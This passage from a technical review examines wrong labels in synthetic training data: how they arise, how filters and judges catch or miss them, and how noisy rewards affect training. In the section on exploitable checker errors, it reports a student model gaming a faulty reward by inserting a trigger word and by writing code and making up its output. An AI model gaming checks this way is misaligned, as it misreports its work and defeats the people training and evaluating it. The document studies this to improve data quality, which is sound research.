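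Label errors from programs therefore come in clusters. If a developer makes 1,000 variants from each of 100 seeds and two of the programs are wrong, 2,000 labels are wrong, all of them in two families. Which variants an auditor checks matters as much as how many. Suppose 2% of programs always give wrong answers. Checking one variant from each of 149 families has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while checking 149 variants from ten families has an 18% chance.

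Faults that affect only a few values, such as a count smaller than one pack, are harder to find. If every program mislabelled 1% of its variants, an audit of 209 variants would find no errors 12% of the time. Deliberately drawing values near the boundaries would find such faults sooner than drawing more at random. Clustered errors are easy to repair, because one correction to a program fixes every label in the family.

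### Labels predicted by a teacher

A program can label a variant only if it can compute the answer from the variant's values. Conceptual questions and proofs need another source of labels. Cheng and colleagues made 871 variants of 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They had language models validate the answers and reported the results separately.

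Relying on programs can also distort the training set. Changes meant to make the AMO-Bench problems harder made them easier, raising the average accuracy of 16 models from 31.8% to 44.6%. According to Cheng and colleagues, one likely reason is that when code must compute a problem's answer, the problem tends to end up with values that allow a brute-force search instead of requiring an insight, as the original problems did.

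A teacher model can attempt any question, including one that has no answer. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the faults in synthetic mathematics into four types for questions and three for answers. The paper presents a test of whether models can detect errors. Models wrote many of its faulty questions on purpose, so the proportions in the test don't show how common each fault is in ordinary training data, but the types are still useful. This table applies them to the pens problem.

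| Fault | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | Expression | "Pens cost £2 for 3 and pencils cost £1 each; what do 12 of them cost?" |
| In the question | Missing condition | "Pens come in packs of 3; what do 12 pens cost?" |
| In the question | Contradiction | "Pens cost £2 for 3, and any 3 pens cost £4; what do 12 pens cost?" |
| In the question | Unrealistic | "A teacher shares 12 pens so that every pupil gets exactly 5; how many pupils are there?" |
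| In the answer | Logic | 12 pens at £2 each cost £24 |
| In the answer | Computation | 12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £6 |
| In the answer | Expression | "Four packs at £2 each", with no total |

When an example has several faults, the annotators record the earliest one that invalidates it. A better teacher can correct the faults in the last three rows. It can't supply a right answer for the first four, so it has to detect the fault and decline to answer.

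In HEAPA, a student model creates variants by making small changes to the numbers in a problem and leaving the rest alone. The teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, then judges whether each variant is well posed and, if so, gives a numerical answer. The system accepted 68.9% of about 281,000 proposed variants. The teacher judged 27.7% to be ambiguous or unsolvable, which accounts for most of the rejections. That is a high rate for a method that changes only numbers, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the small size of the models that wrote the variants.

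In a manual audit of 400 accepted problems, 1.2% had wrong labels, with 1.5% in the sample from one set of seeds and 0.8% in the sample from the other. Each sample had 200 problems, so a plain count of errors would give a multiple of 0.5%, which 0.8% is not. The overall rate is best treated as about one in a hundred. Even five errors in exactly 400 problems would be compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 3%. The 1.2% is close to the lowest level of deliberate label corruption that Wang and colleagues tested.

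The choice of teacher makes a large difference. In *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code to explore a seed problem, turns it into a harder one and proposes a solution. A second agent running on the same model checks that solution for flaws. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, then reviewed the problems that passed. It confirmed all 98 that Gemini 3 Pro had produced and approved, but only 74 of the 90 from Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures measure agreement between models, so they miss any mistake the judge shares with the teacher.

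Early teacher models were much less accurate. For Self-Instruct in 2022, one of the researchers checked 200 examples written by GPT-3 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. All three parts were valid in 54% of the examples. Wang and colleagues argued that many of the faulty examples could still help a model learn to follow instructions because they were partly correct or in the right format. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning with a single reference answer.

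### Labels established by a proof or a test

A computer-checked proof gives the most reliable label, but only for the formal statement it proves. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) shows how often people get such statements wrong. Its makers translated theorems from 50 research papers into formal language by hand, reviewed the results, and then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, look for discrepancies. The models found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers. For another seven, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The makers fixed all of these problems before releasing the dataset.

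These were not mutated examples, and research theorems are probably harder to translate than most training problems. The risk still applies to variants, because mutating a faulty formal statement passes the fault on to them.

Tests give weaker labels than proofs because they check a program on a limited number of inputs. They can also reject correct programs. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) examined a benchmark of scientific programming problems and ran each reference solution against its own tests. It found reference answers that were wrong or impossible to reproduce, tolerances that were too tight, grading that depended on a random-number generator, and conventions that the question never stated. Some prompts were cut short or contradicted themselves. Defects like these had made models look less capable than they were. In training, they would cause correct answers to go unrewarded.

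When the tests are synthetic as well, their expected outputs need labels of their own. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models for programming contests using only synthetic tasks, solutions and tests. They did not mutate complete seeds. Instead, models built new tasks out of programming concepts extracted from 10,000 existing code samples. The labels came from a vote:

1. A model writes inputs for testing each task.
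2. Several model-written solutions run on every input, and the most common output becomes the expected one.
3. The solution that best matches the expected outputs on half of the tests, with larger inputs counting for more, becomes the reference solution if it also does well on the other half.

When solutions vote on a label, a mistake that most of them share becomes the label. Wu and colleagues measured this on 500 real contest problems with known outputs. Voting among four solutions gave the right output 94.4% of the time, and voting among 16 raised that only to 95.1%. If the mistakes were independent, the extra votes would have removed many more of them. In a separate comparison, four solutions from one model gave 89.9% correct outputs, while two solutions from each of two models gave 92.6%. So voting also leaves errors clustered where the models tend to make the same mistakes.

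Wu and colleagues also had people check 150 of the synthetic tasks, and found that 10% were not well defined, 12.7% had a wrong reference solution, and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. Nearly all of the wrong outputs (94%) occurred because the task asked for a function without specifying a standard input and output format, which left the expected output empty. Wu and colleagues added a rule that removes such tasks. Without them, only about one task in the sample would have had wrong expected outputs.

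### Why the error rates are hard to compare

| Audit | Source of the label | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, same computation | Program, anchored to the seed | 209 variants that had passed automatic checks | None rejected |
| Cheng and colleagues, changed computation | Program, with no anchor | 2,299 variants that had passed automatic checks | 24.6% rejected at first, including trivial problems |
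| Wang and colleagues, HEAPA | Teacher | 400 problems that the teacher had accepted | 1.2% wrong labels |
| Wu and colleagues | Vote among model-written solutions | 150 programming tasks | 12.7% wrong reference solutions |
| Wang and colleagues, Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 200 general instructions with their outputs | 42% of outputs incorrect or unacceptable |

Ranking the methods by the last column would be misleading because HEAPA's 1.2% error rate covers only the problems that its teacher kept. The teacher discarded 31% of the proposed problems, so only about 68% of all proposals became correctly labelled training examples. That is less than the 75.4% of VeRA's harder variants that passed their first audit, although VeRA's figure also leaves out whatever its own automatic checks had discarded. The 1.2% describes the data the student trains on, so it is the figure to use when estimating how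 bad labels might affect the student. The 68% measures how well the mutation operator and teacher work together, which makes it more useful for estimating the cost of a usable variant.

The problems also differ. HEAPA's variants change a few numbers, whereas X-Coder's tasks are mostly as hard as difficult contest problems, so a teacher has many more chances to make a mistake. The standards differ too, because whether a response to a general instruction is "acceptable" is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a numerical answer is correct.

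Even for a single set of labels, the error rate depends on whether it is measured per test or per problem. On the 500 real contest problems, the reference solutions that Wu and colleagues selected from eight candidates passed 92.2% of the true tests on average, but passed every test for only 85.0% of the problems. The error rate is therefore about 8% per test or 15% per problem.

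## Checking labels, and what the checks throw away

Developers usually filter variants before training on them. Every filter keeps some examples with wrong labels, which leaves label error in the training set, and rejects some with correct labels. If most of the wrongly rejected examples are of one kind, such as hard problems, the filter also narrows the distribution.

### The error left after filtering

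Let e be the share of wrong labels before filtering. Suppose the filter accepts a share a of the correctly labelled examples and a share b of the wrongly labelled ones. The survivors then make up eb + (1 − e)a of the original set, and the wrong labels among them make up eb, so

remaining error = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a).

Suppose 1,000 variants are filtered with e = 0.2, a = 0.7 and b = 0.1. Of the 800 with correct labels, 560 pass, and of the 200 with wrong labels, 20 pass. The error rate falls from 20% to 3.4% (20 in 580), but only 58% of the variants remain, and the filter discards more correctly labeled variants (240) than mislabeled ones (180).

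A filter multiplies the ratio of wrong labels to right ones by b/a, so the error rate after filtering depends on the error rate before it. If half the labels were wrong to begin with, the same filter would leave an error rate of 12.5%.

A second filter multiplies the ratio again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent filters with these values would cut the error to 0.5% and keep 39% of the variants. But if the second filter accepts the same 20 wrong labels as the first, it removes none of them. A developer therefore needs to know which errors a check tends to miss before adding it.

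### Running code and proving statements

The easiest way to check a label is to run the program that computes it, but VeRA's audit showed that a program can run normally and still return a wrong answer.

If the label is a program, the developer can run it against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checks that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Wrong programs can pass thin tests. When researchers expanded the tests in the coding benchmark HumanEval 80-fold, models' scores fell by as much as 19 to 29%. Tests written by a model can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that models had written to repair weak ones were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

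A program that compares two final answers may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they recognised on average 86 to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they recognised 35 to 58% of the correct answers. A filter built on such a checker has a low b, but it discards good examples because of their formatting.

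Formal proof is stricter, but a model can still make errors when it translates the problem into formal language. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers and then proved them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A proof filter also discards every true statement that the prover fails to prove.

### Agreement between sampled answers

A developer without a reference answer can have the teacher solve each variant several times and keep only the variants whose answers agree. This works badly when the attempts share a mistake, as does voting on X-Coder's test outputs.

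Two teachers that are both right 80% of the time can leave different error rates after a filter that keeps a variant only if three answers match. The first teacher has an 80% chance of being right on every attempt at every variant. Even if its wrong answers to a variant are always the same, all three answers are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so 1.5% of the kept labels are wrong. The second teacher always solves 80% of the variants and repeats the same mistake on each of the other 20%. Its three answers always match, so the filter keeps every variant and the error rate stays at 20%.

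Misreadings are a likely source of the second pattern. A teacher that always prices pens pro rata will answer £8.67 to the 13-pen question every time. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the most common answer was wrong for 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and for 73% of those in the harder 2024 AIME. Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Another study in the survey found that the errors of nine leading models acting as judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

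### A model as judge

To check VeRA's harder variants, Cheng and colleagues gave a judge model each question five times in shuffled order, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one. The judge marked each answer correct or incorrect, and a variant passed if at least four of the five verdicts accepted the program's answer or rejected an altered one. If the program's answer is wrong, a good judge rejects it both times, so at most three verdicts count toward passing and the variant fails.

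To see why the threshold matters, suppose a judge gets each verdict right nine times in ten, independently. Requiring at least four of the five matches would accept 92% of right labels and 14% of wrong ones. Requiring all five would lower those shares to 59% and 0.7%.

Cheng and colleagues calibrated the real judge against human judgements on 50 AIME items. Requiring four of the five verdicts gave one false acceptance and three false rejections, while requiring all five gave no false acceptances but 14 false rejections. They chose four and relied on the human audit to find any wrong labels the judge accepted. One false acceptance is too few to estimate b with any precision. GPT-5 was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have misread some questions the same way in both roles.

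A single judge can perform poorly on harder material. In a side study, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge 195 candidate answers to 58 difficult competition problems. Each problem had one correct candidate and two or three wrong ones. They compared a single judge with a debate among five copies of the model, each with different checking instructions. The debate accepted an answer only if at least three copies found positive support for it. The table shows averages over three runs of each method, and the results of applying the filtering formula to a set in which 20% of labels are wrong.

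| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 52% | 64% |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 18% | 2% |
| Error left, if e = 0.2 | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of examples surviving, if e = 0.2 | 45% | 51% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while the debate reduced both. It took up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one and still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, partly because the hardest solutions were difficult to check.

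A better teacher can make a judge less useful. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models to solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and to judge the solutions. They found that judges had more trouble detecting errors from strong solvers than from weak ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17%. As a teacher improves, e falls but b rises, so filtering removes a smaller proportion of the remaining errors.

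### Solving the variant afresh

Another check hides the label and has a strong model solve the variant from scratch. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-5 for their synthetic programming tasks and removed about 36.9% of them because GPT-5's program passed none of the tests. They reasoned that if such a capable model fails every test, the task is probably ambiguous or underspecified. This inference is fair when the solver is much stronger than the tasks require, though wrong expected outputs in the tests could also make it fail them all. A weaker solver may fail because the problem is too hard for it.

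If the label is right and the solver has a chance p of finding the answer on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts matches is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With four attempts, the filter keeps 94% of the sound problems that the solver gets right half the time, but only 19% of those it gets right one time in 20. Sixteen attempts would raise the 19% to 56%, but would also give a wrong label 12 more chances to match one of the solver's answers.

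*Magistral* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on existing mathematics problems that were filtered for difficulty in two stages. A weaker solver alone would probably have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable, so the second stage used a stronger solver to try each problem 16 times, then dropped the easiest problems and those still unsolved. The filter reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000. Many of the removed problems were too easy to be useful, so the reduction does not measure how many were faulty.

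### Human review

People can notice an ambiguity that every model misses, but only if they work through the problem. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions about company finances and medical research to make them harder while keeping the answers the same. They then asked people whether 40 of the rewritten questions still contained the evidence needed for the original answer. A model-based check had accepted half of the 40 and rejected the rest. In majority votes among three people, 39 passed, including 19 of the 20 that the model had rejected.

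The model, rather than the reviewers, could have been wrong, so Kumaran and colleagues tested it on 21 more pairs of questions, some of which they had deliberately spoiled by changing key evidence. Its judgments matched their labels 85.7% of the time. This suggests, but does not prove, that the reviewers had accepted many faulty questions. Kumaran and colleagues had not verified the reviewers' expertise. VeRA's auditors solved every problem themselves, which takes much longer, so a developer can usually do this only for a sample.

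### Hard problems are the first to go

So far *a* has been a single number, but it usually varies with difficulty. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, measured this variation for a solvability filter, in which a model classifies each problem as solvable or not. They ran the filter on the 500 human-written problems of MATH-500, where nearly every rejection should be a mistake.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Kept | Share kept | Share of the set before | Share of the set after |
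|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 37 | 86.0% | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 77.1% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 68.8% | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 68 | 50.7% | 26.8% | 19.5% |

The filter kept 349 problems, or 69.8%. It also narrowed the set, because it removed a larger share of the hardest problems, which went from the largest group to the second smallest. The filter was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably reject fewer sound problems. But the same model solves 83.6% of the larger test set from which these problems come, so it probably rejected many that it could have solved.

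Judges that check answers have the same bias. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder, across model families and subjects, but their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi reported that 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. If the acceptance rate for correct answers (a) falls with difficulty and the rate for wrong answers (b) does not, b/a rises. Fewer hard problems then survive the check, and the survivors are more likely to have wrong labels than the easy problems that survive, even if both groups began with the same error rate.

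Tests written by a model can add to the problem. Suppose each test independently has a 90% chance of being right for an easy task and a 70% chance for a hard one. A correct program then passes two tests 81% of the time on the easy task and 49% on the hard one. With four tests, those rates fall to 66% and 24%. Each extra test makes the filter reject more correct programs, especially on tasks where the tests are least reliable.

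Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of loss in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They generated programming problems, solutions and tests with a teacher model and kept only solutions that passed one, two, three or four tests. For each threshold, they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 70,000 of these solutions and a fixed set of public data. Each additional test removed a disproportionate share of the problems that another model had rated as hard. The student's average score rose by 3 points when solutions had to pass two tests instead of one, but fell again with three or four. In a separate comparison, students scored 6 points higher when 40% of the synthetic problems were hard and 20% easy than when the proportions were reversed, even though the solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

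### Students trained on filtered and unfiltered data

Seegmiller and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps a student model. One model produced 150,000 mathematics problems by suggesting ways to make seed problems harder and then making the edits, and a second model wrote three solutions to each. The researchers applied six rules for choosing what to keep, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on each resulting set, and averaged its scores on two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They repeated the comparison with every set cut to 45,000 problems, the size of the smallest set.

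| Rule | Problems kept | Score with all kept problems | Score with 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Judged solvable, best-rated solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| No filter, majority answer if there is one, otherwise the first | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

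The student trained on the most strictly filtered data scored lowest. The fourth and last rows differ only in 60,000 problems for which all three answers disagreed. At most one of the three can be right, so many of the added labels must have been wrong, yet including these problems raised the score by 1.7 points. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget for generating problems, covering more of them matters more than having reliable solutions.

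The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the third column. Every student trained for five passes through its data, so the one with 150,000 problems got more than three times as much training as the one with 45,000. When the datasets were the same size, the six rules came within 0.7 points of each other, and filtering made little difference. So a developer who can easily generate replacements for the rejected problems may lose little by filtering. The results also apply only to supervised fine-tuning, and the seeds came from the training sets of the same two benchmarks.

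Other experiments have found some benefit from filtering. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained students on a teacher's attempts at command-line tasks, with and without the attempts that failed an automatic check. For one type of task, removing the failures cut the data from 35,100 records to 25,400 and barely changed the score (56.0 to 56.4). For a harder type, it cut the data from 7,100 records to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Both gains are within the reported margins of about 2 to 3 points, but removing half the data for the harder tasks did no visible harm. In *SPARQ* (2025), dropping synthetic problems that were easy for a solver improved performance by 0.075% with a smaller dataset and reduced it with a larger one.

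Some of the disagreement may come from how the checks are used. A check can discard a problem, or it can choose the best of several answers to it, which improves the label without losing the problem. In the last row of the FLAMES table, agreement is used to choose answers, and the result was 0.7 points higher than taking the first solution to the same 150,000 problems. Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect in competitive programming. With 64,000 tasks each, a student trained on solutions chosen by their voting and testing procedure scored 53.4, compared with 47.0 for one trained on unchecked solutions. Gureja and colleagues found that, with the mix of problems held fixed, students trained on solutions that passed the tests scored 3 points higher than those trained on solutions that failed.

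With better tests, the filter can also be less strict. Gureja and colleagues had the teacher write tests aimed at unusual cases and untested parts of a solution, and students did better when the filter accepted programs that passed 70% of the tests than when it required all of them. With simpler tests, the 70% threshold made students worse because it let in too many faulty programs.

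## What wrong labels do to a trained model

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. A model can often learn the right rule when 30% of its labels are wrong at random, but it can learn a wrong rule when only 10% are wrong in the same way.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose a task has K classes and each label is wrong with probability e, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Among many examples of one kind, the correct class appears with frequency 1 − e and each wrong class with frequency e/(K − 1). The correct class stays the most frequent while

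1 − e > e/(K − 1), or equivalently e < 1 − 1/K.

A student model that learns the most common label for each kind of example can tolerate wrong labels as long as the right label remains the most common. If the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the limit is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. More data helps, because a wrong label can be the most common by chance in a small sample. With two classes and 30% of labels wrong, the majority of five labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. A large model that makes several passes through the data may memorise individual wrong labels instead.

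To see why a pattern in the errors matters, suppose the shop in the pens problem sells only whole packs of three, so 12 pens cost £8 and 13 cost £10. An operator makes 1,000 variants, of which 900 ask for a multiple of three and 100 ask for a number that requires part of a pack. If a random fault replaces 100 labels with arbitrary prices, about ten of them fall on the part-pack questions, and the student can still learn from the other 90 that it must round up to a whole pack.

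Now suppose the labelling program has no random fault but calculates prices pro rata. Again 100 labels are wrong, but this time they belong to all 100 part-pack questions, such as £8.67 for 13 pens and £9.33 for 14. Pro rata pricing fits all 1,000 labels, so nothing in the data favours the correct rule. Ten thousand variants would contain 1,000 examples of the mistake and still no correct part-pack label. A student that learned this rule would get full marks on a test set labelled by the same program.

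Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this as a sum. Let P be the true probabilities of each label given the text, P_S the labeller's probabilities, and P̂ what the student learns. Then

expected error ≈ D(P ‖ P_S) + E[D(P_S ‖ P̂)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Random errors also add to the first term, but while they leave the correct class on top, a student that picks the likeliest class can still be right.

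### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

Lu and Smith took real texts from four classification datasets, had small Qwen2.5 models label them, and trained a classifier called RoBERTa on the labeled texts. They repeated each training run five times. The table compares classifiers trained on the datasets' original labels with classifiers trained on a 7-billion-parameter model's labels.

| Task | Accuracy (%), original → model labels | Macro-F1, original → model labels | Same prediction in all five runs (%), original → model labels |
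|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 → 93.0 | 93.8 → 92.9 | 90 → 87 |
| Shop products | 96.3 → 92.7 | 96.2 → 92.9 | 95 → 69 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 → 71.5 | 79.4 → 60.6 | 82 → 30 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 → 83.9 | 75.2 → 56.5 | 89 → 77 |

Macro-F1 scores each class separately and gives every class equal weight, so it falls sharply when a student fails on rare classes. It fell by about 19 points on both the manifestos and the tweets, where some classes are much rarer than others. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labeller and the student both did worst on the rare classes. Many texts from these classes were in the training set under another class's label, so the student had fewer correct examples to learn from. Students trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the data grew.

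On the manifestos, only 30% of predictions were the same in all five runs, although overall accuracy varied little between runs. This instability matters to anyone who relies on individual predictions.

Lu and Smith did not compare these students with ones trained on an equal number of random errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the pattern of the errors. Their attempts to repair the labels give a hint. Accuracy on the manifestos stayed at 71.1% when they restored the original labels where the model was least confident, but rose to 81.6% when they restored them where the model's label changed with the examples in its prompt. The model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to its mistakes.

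An older experiment isolates the effect of the labels more cleanly. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023), GPT-3 wrote texts for requested classes in eight classification tasks. When the researchers pushed it towards less common wording, the texts became more varied but matched their labels less often. Correcting all the labels in the most varied datasets, without changing any text, raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on them by 14.4 percentage points. Removing texts that fitted no class had no consistent effect.

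In most of the tasks, the corrections came from a classifier trained on real data instead of from people, so some of the 14.4 points may reflect what the classifier learned from that data. Chung and colleagues also combined runs that had 15 to 18 seed examples with runs that had none, so the result applies only partly to data made from seeds.

### How a wrong reward changes the student

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compares a student model's attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward across the attempts, usually divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

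Let f be the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer, and g the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer earns 1 − g on average and a wrong answer earns f, so the gap between them is

(1 − g) − f = 1 − f − g.

If f is 0.1 and g is 0.2, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, but the right answer still gets the higher reward.

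A wrong reference answer can instead make training favor a wrong answer over the right one. Suppose the correct price of 15 pens is £10, but the variant kept the seed's label of £8. In eight attempts, the student answers £10 five times, £8 twice and £12 once. The two £8 answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 0.25. After scaling, each £8 answer scores +1.73, while each correct £10 answer scores −0.58, the same as £12. On this problem g is 1, because the check rejects every right answer, and f is the share of wrong answers that match the label. The gap is therefore −f, which is −2/3 here.

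If the label had been £8,000, no attempt would have matched it, so all eight rewards would have been zero and the student would have learned nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an inactive wrong label. An active wrong label is one that the student can produce. This distinction doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student towards the label whether or not the student would ever have given that answer.

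Inactive labels, which are wrong answers that the model is unlikely to write, still reduce how much it improves with training. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some of the answers with inactive labels. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 24.8% before training. It rose to 44.5% with 10% of labels replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%.

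In another run with half the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues found that the student at first improved on mislabelled problems about as fast as on the others. All problems train the same weights, so practice on the correctly labelled ones helped with the rest. Later, its performance on the mislabelled problems fell behind. Correct labels could help a student in the same way if the errors in the pens variants are scattered, but not if every part-pack label is wrong, because then it has no correct example of rounding up to learn from.

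### A threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where reward errors stop slowing a student down and start making it worse. They write J for the gap 1 − f − g, and p for the probability that the student gets a given problem wrong. In a simplified model of training, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so J alone sets the direction:

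- If J is above zero, the student makes fewer and fewer mistakes.
- If J is zero, it drifts.
- If J is below zero, it gets worse until it is always wrong.

The title refers to the prediction that, while J is positive, reward errors change the rate of learning but not where it ends up.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

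| Wrong programs accepted (f) | Right programs rejected (g) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The equation may also explain why false acceptances did more harm than false rejections when J was 0.3 in both cases. For a problem the student gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.19 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.44 if they are all false acceptances. J/σ is then more than twice as large with false rejections, so learning should start more than twice as fast.

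Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether students with noisy rewards eventually catch up. Many training set-ups penalise a student for moving too far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J, so extra steps would not close the gap.

The threshold also applies to each problem separately. If 5% of variants have wrong reference answers and the check is otherwise perfect, J is 1 on 95% of the problems and zero or negative on the rest. The average J is well above zero, but training still rewards the student for wrong answers on any mislabelled problem where it can produce the incorrect reference answer.

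### Errors that a student can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues' random flips are unpredictable, so a student can't exploit them. Real checkers tend to make the same mistakes on the same tasks, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they added faults:

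- Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but had little effect on the final score.
- Rejecting correct answers in a common format also slowed learning, until the student switched to another format.
- Accepting any answer close to the right one stalled it. By about step 50 nearly every attempt earned a reward, so the student had little reason to become more exact.
- Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word had an effect that depended on the word.

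When the word was "Certainly", the student added it to the start of mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the student wrote code and then made up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

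Pro rata labels on part-pack questions resemble the harmful faults because they reward a simple method that conflicts with the correct one. But some persistent errors do little damage. In a study Gupta and Joshi describe, weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

### The dispute over robustness

Several studies in 2025 suggested that label quality barely matters in this kind of training. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and reported that its MATH-500 score came within 5% of the same model's score when trained on correct answers. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, their model reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips.

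In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones, and removed 16.4% of the data. They then inspected 100 of the remaining examples by hand and found no correct labels.

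When the same model was trained on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong labels, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with correct labels, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training.

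Random whole numbers as labels did even more damage, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a label the student never produces only wastes its attempts. The student may have matched some of the numbers by luck and learned from those matches.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain English into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original questions were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The 62% error rate is much higher than in most of the audited sets of variants, so the result is weak evidence of what an error rate of one or two per cent would do.

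The finding by Lv and colleagues may be compatible with these results because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, flipped rewards and wrong reference answers are different kinds of error. Flipping the rewards on a question rewards every wrong answer, so none is reinforced much. A wrong reference answer rewards only one answer, and Zhu and Kang's labels were mistakes that the model already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because it was rewarded for mistakes it was already making. Still, Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing when they randomly flipped the rewards on half the questions, as the threshold predicts, and a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

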